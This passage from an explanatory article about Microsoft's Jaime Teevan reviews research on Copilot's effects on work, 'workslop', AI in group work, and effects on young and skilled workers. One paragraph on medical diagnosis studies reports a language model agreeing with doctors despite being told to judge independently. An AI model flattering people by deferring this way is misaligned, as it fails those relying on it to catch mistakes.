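The estimated saving depends on how it is measured. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered 56 firms and counted only the time people spent reading emails. By that measure, Copilot users saved about half an hour a week. The later paper counted whole sessions in Outlook, which could include gaps of up to fifteen minutes between emails, so it would overstate the saving for anyone who started checking email in fewer batches. But the earlier measure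 left out time spent writing replies, so the true saving is probably somewhere between the two.

The evidence on documents weakened between the two papers. In January 2025 the researchers reported that Copilot users finished Word documents 12% faster, a statistically significant result. In May the overall effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The later analysis covered only regular Word users and adjusted for the tendency of workers at the same firm to change their habits together. That adjustment usually makes an estimate less certain. Documents with several authors still showed a clear gain of about three days out of twelve. Copilot may have helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits more than it helped them write.

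Meetings didn't get shorter, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. Perhaps people got more done in the same time, but the data can't show that.

Microsoft had an obvious interest in the outcome. Three of the May paper's four authors worked at Microsoft Research, the fourth was at Harvard Business School, and Microsoft's marketing staff recruited the firms. Those firms wanted to try Copilot early, so they may have been unusually willing to make it work. But the random draw makes the comparison fair within each firm, and the researchers published the results for meetings and documents along with the more flattering one for email. They didn't claim to have measured productivity. Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), which found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.

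Dillon and colleagues suggest that email changed most because people can change their email habits on their own, whereas shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement. They looked for larger effects among workers with more close colleagues who had Copilot and found no clear difference. But even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had a license on average, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole team uses Copilot.

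## What does she do now, and what does she say about AI and work?

Teevan is still Chief Scientist and Technical Fellow at Microsoft, where her job is to bring research into the company's products. A page from HumanX, an AI conference where she spoke in 2026, gives her that title. The page is among the most recent evidence of her position, since it already advertises the conference's March 2027 event.

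Teevan's biographies don't name her manager. On October 1, 2026, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky to depart* that Roslansky, who oversaw Office and LinkedIn, and Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, were leaving. Much of Teevan's work concerns Office, and many of her co-authors are researchers, but it is unclear whether either departure changed anything for her.

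She also holds three posts outside the company:

- University of Washington Information School: affiliate professor, since 2012
- Shutterstock: director since July 2024 (Shutterstock still listed her in June 2026)
- Yale University: member of the Board of Trustees since July 2025, elected by alumni

She sat on the Computing Research Association's board from 2017 to 2025.

### From individuals to groups

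The Copilot trial mostly measured how an AI assistant affected individual workers. Since 2024, Teevan has argued that the next gains will come from groups.

In a 2024 episode of Microsoft's *WorkLab*, she said people tend to start by using AI on their own email and documents, although all work is "inherently collaborative". She compared AI with digital maps. At first people printed directions from a website and used them like a paper map. Then phones gave drivers turn-by-turn directions. Once enough drivers had such phones, software could use their speeds to predict traffic and reroute people. Improving one driver's map would not have made this possible. Ride-hailing apps came later, and she thinks AI at work does not yet have an equivalent.

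Her own examples were more modest. Someone can paste hundreds of written survey answers into Excel and ask Copilot for the main themes. When Microsoft was planning the first Copilot features, two teams wrote documents that seemed to set out very different visions. They gave both documents to a language model and asked what was similar, what was different and what they needed to settle. The teams turned out to agree on most things and had two disputes to resolve.

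In *From One to Many*, her keynote at a 2025 conference for users of Microsoft's SharePoint software, Teevan made the same case for AI that supports a group's goals and shared knowledge. That December, *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe et al., 2025) summarized a year of research on AI and work from inside and outside the company. Teevan, one of its eleven editors, wrote in her introduction that the previous year's report had shown large gains for individuals and that the next frontier was "collective productivity".

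At UNLEASH America 2026, a Las Vegas conference for human resources managers, Teevan said the biggest mistake an organization can make now is to pursue individual productivity without thinking about collective efficiency, according to UNLEASH. She joked that the future of work surely isn't people using AI to write documents that other people use AI to summarize.

She reasons that when AI saves one person time, it can take up other people's. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a ten-page report and saves two hours. If fifteen colleagues each spend an extra ten minutes working out which parts they can trust, the company loses two and a half hours and ends up half an hour worse off. Anyone who measures only the analyst's time will see a gain. The common name for such material is "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance or contains mistakes.

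Teevan told UNLEASH that the solution depends on a company's processes as much as on the technology. She wants teams to share their goals, background information and decisions, and to agree on who is responsible for what the AI produces.

### Is she right about groups?

Microsoft sells Copilot licenses by the person. If AI helps mainly when whole teams use it and store their shared knowledge where the AI can read it, customers have a reason to buy a license for everyone. Teevan may well be right, but her employer would profit from the advice, so evidence from outside Microsoft should be given more weight.

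Some evidence supports her warning. Butler and colleagues cite a survey of 1,150 American employees by Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025). In it, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that it made up about 15% of the content they received. Most of it passed between peers, though some went up to managers or down from them.

The survey may overstate the problem, because recipients judged both whether something was AI-generated and whether it was good. Other studies in the same report found that people rate identical work lower when they believe its author used AI. Some of what people called workslop may have been ordinary bad writing, or decent writing they distrusted. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible, and it may be one reason the large gains in single-task studies didn't show up in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish data.

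The idea that the next big gains will come from groups has less support. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found that one person with AI did as well, on average, as two people working together without it. A manager could reasonably conclude that AI makes smaller teams possible, and Butler and colleagues take that possibility seriously. They describe one future in which AI lets large groups form quickly around a problem and then disband, and another in which a single person with a powerful model runs a billion-dollar company.

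The most encouraging result for Teevan comes from Tessler and colleagues (2024), who tested an AI mediator in discussions of public issues. The mediator turned people's differing opinions into a group statement, which helped them agree and made them less polarized. But finding common ground on a public issue is different from launching a product, where agreement is useful only if the plan is good.

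At Microsoft, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to office work. They gave each member of a group different information, which the group had to combine to make a good decision, much as each person on a hiring committee might know something different about the candidates. Some groups had an AI facilitator, some had a human one, and some had none. Groups with the AI scored 22% higher on a measure of information sharing than groups with no facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator changed the groups' decisions.

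AI can also make group work worse. In a laboratory study by Bangerl and colleagues (2025), groups that brainstormed with a language model had about as many ideas as groups without one, but did less to develop them. The effect continued when those groups worked without the model.

Teevan's warning about individual productivity is therefore better supported than her forecast about groups, though her introduction adds the condition that AI will help people work together "only if built correctly". The report says that AI has raised productivity more for individuals than for teams. Microsoft's *New Future of Work*, an April 2026 article that she wrote with nine colleagues, makes the stronger claim that teams using AI often do worse than one person using it.

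### A tool or a collaborator?

Also in April 2026, Teevan hosted an episode of *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast, with three of the report's editors, Jenna Butler, Jake Hofman and Rebecca Janssen, as guests. They discussed whether people should think of AI as a tool or as a collaborator.

Older software follows exact instructions and gives the same result every time, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and sometimes it is wrong. Teevan thought the word "collaborator" was useful because it helps people stop expecting software that just follows instructions. Hofman said checking an AI's work felt much like checking the work of a talented student who doesn't get everything right.

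Butler described a study that compared software developers on the same team, with the same code and manager, where one used AI heavily and another didn't. The heavy users were more likely to see AI as a collaborator. When it failed, they wondered whether they had explained the task badly, and tried again. Those who saw it as a tool assumed it had a fixed purpose and used it only for that. Developers who had early success with AI may have come to see it as a collaborator as a result, so the study doesn't show that seeing it that way led them to use it more.

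Janssen's team came closer to testing cause and effect. They trained two groups, presenting AI as a collaborator to the first and concentrating on its technical capabilities with the second. The first group had a better experience and produced different results, though Janssen didn't give figures because the team was still writing the paper.

Teevan was less sure than her colleagues. She worried that comparing AI to a person could limit people's imagination, since AI can do things no colleague can, such as reading and combining comments from thousands of people at once. She had been looking for a better metaphor but admitted that she didn't have one yet. The April article makes a stronger claim, that organizations that treat AI as a "collaborative partner" are getting the biggest benefits. Neither study on the podcast compared organizations, so they don't justify a claim that strong.

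Two medical studies in the 2025 report suggest that how people and AI work together matters more than what the arrangement is called. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written descriptions of difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult a language model did only slightly better than doctors with their usual reference sources, and worse than the model alone. Everett and colleagues (2025) had the model compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and combine the two. Doctors who worked this way did clearly better than those with the usual sources.

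Even so, on these cases, doctors working with the model only matched the model working alone. The model also tended to agree with the doctor even when the researchers had told it to form an independent opinion, which is a serious fault in a collaborator meant to catch mistakes.

Teevan firmly distinguishes AI from a colleague on accountability, which she told UNLEASH "lives with humans." A manager can ask a colleague to explain a mistake and bear the consequences, but a company that blames its software still has to decide who should have checked it.

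### Who benefits, and what may people lose?

In their April article, Teevan and her colleagues say the benefits of AI are real but unevenly spread. The 2025 report covers several kinds of inequality, including a gender gap. In a large American survey from 2024, 29% of men and 24% of women used generative AI at work. That gap may be closing, since by mid-2025 there was no longer one among ChatGPT's consumer users, based on the gender their first names suggested.

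Even if women and men use AI equally, women may benefit less. Gai and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the competence of software engineers who had submitted identical code. When raters were told that the engineer had used AI, they rated men 6% lower and women 13% lower. A woman who follows her employer's advice to use AI might therefore hurt her reputation more than a man would. The evidence is mixed, though. Reif and colleagues (2025) found a penalty for using AI in several occupations but no difference between men and women, and Kadoma and colleagues (2025) found that people more often suspected male freelancers of using it. In two of the studies, the penalty was smaller when the person judging the work had experience with AI.

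Age may matter more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The 16% figure in the April article probably comes from a later version of the same study.

The 13% figure is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean that 13% of young people in exposed jobs were laid off. For example, the relative fall would be about 13% if young workers' employment had grown by 9% in the less exposed jobs and fallen by 5% in the exposed ones. The researchers checked whether trouble at particular firms or the spread of remote work could explain the result, but they couldn't rule out every other cause. In a separate study of résumés and job advertisements, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms slowed their hiring of junior staff after adopting AI.

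Large studies in the United States found no significant effect on overall unemployment or job openings, in line with the Danish result. This is compatible with a decline among workers in their early twenties, since they are a small part of the labor force and older workers may have gained. Younger workers likely fared worse than older ones because junior jobs depend less on experience, which is harder to automate. Junior jobs are also where people get that experience, and Teevan and her colleagues warn that automating them could leave fewer experts later.

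Experienced workers may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to help find polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous. After three months, the doctors had become significantly worse at finding precancerous growths without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the decline. But it took place in real clinics, and doctors still need the skill when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

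People also have to notice when the AI is wrong. In a Microsoft survey of 1,800 employees, Benzing and colleagues (2025) found that about two in three trusted AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and that 60% did not check AI output for accuracy. In 2017 Teevan worried about a doctor who simply believes a program's output. The survey results suggest that many office workers do something similar, although most of their mistakes are less harmful.

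### Who gets to choose?

Teevan's other main theme is that people can decide how AI changes their work. In her introduction to the 2025 report, she wrote that the future of work is "something we create together". On the podcast, she laughed about her introductions to earlier editions. In 2021 she had written that work would never be the same again, in 2022 that it was changing faster than it had in a generation, and in 2023 that it had gone through two generational shifts. She now sees remote work, hybrid work and AI as parts of one long change in how computers help people get things done.

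There is good evidence that an AI assistant can build a skill or weaken it, depending partly on how its makers present its advice. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) compared ways of giving people AI advice and found that people made more accurate decisions and learned more when the AI gave them relevant explanations but left the decision to them. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) kept the recommendation but changed the explanation. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why the AI's choice was different. People then got better at making such decisions on their own, with no loss of accuracy.

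But workers don't usually make those choices. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has no say in whether companies automate junior work. Butler described software engineers whose managers gave them AI tools and expected more output. The engineers didn't know how to produce more with the tools, but they worked harder in the old way, so the tools appeared to have made them more productive. Hofman said product teams are under so much pressure to release their work that they are unlikely to study the wider effects unless their leaders tell them to.

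Teevan's message therefore fits the human resources managers she addressed at UNLEASH better than it fits their employees. She told the managers that AI "is not something that is happening to us", and urged them to give people time to play with it and to be open about using it themselves. Employees would have an actual part in the choice if they helped design the technology they use. Butler and colleagues also cite research, some of it from long before AI, showing that companies get more lasting improvements in productivity and well-being when workers do this.

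Teevan herself has said less about jobs. On the podcast, Janssen explained the employment research, and Teevan asked whether AI was having no effect on the wider labor market or the effect just hadn't shown up yet. Janssen thought it was probably both, and Teevan made no forecast. Microsoft's *News & features* also lists an interview about AI and careers that she gave to Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University.

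At UNLEASH, she raised three practical risks for employers: extra work for colleagues, polished writing that hides poor content, and confusion over who is responsible. She took no position there or on the podcast on regulating AI, or on whether advanced systems could escape human control.
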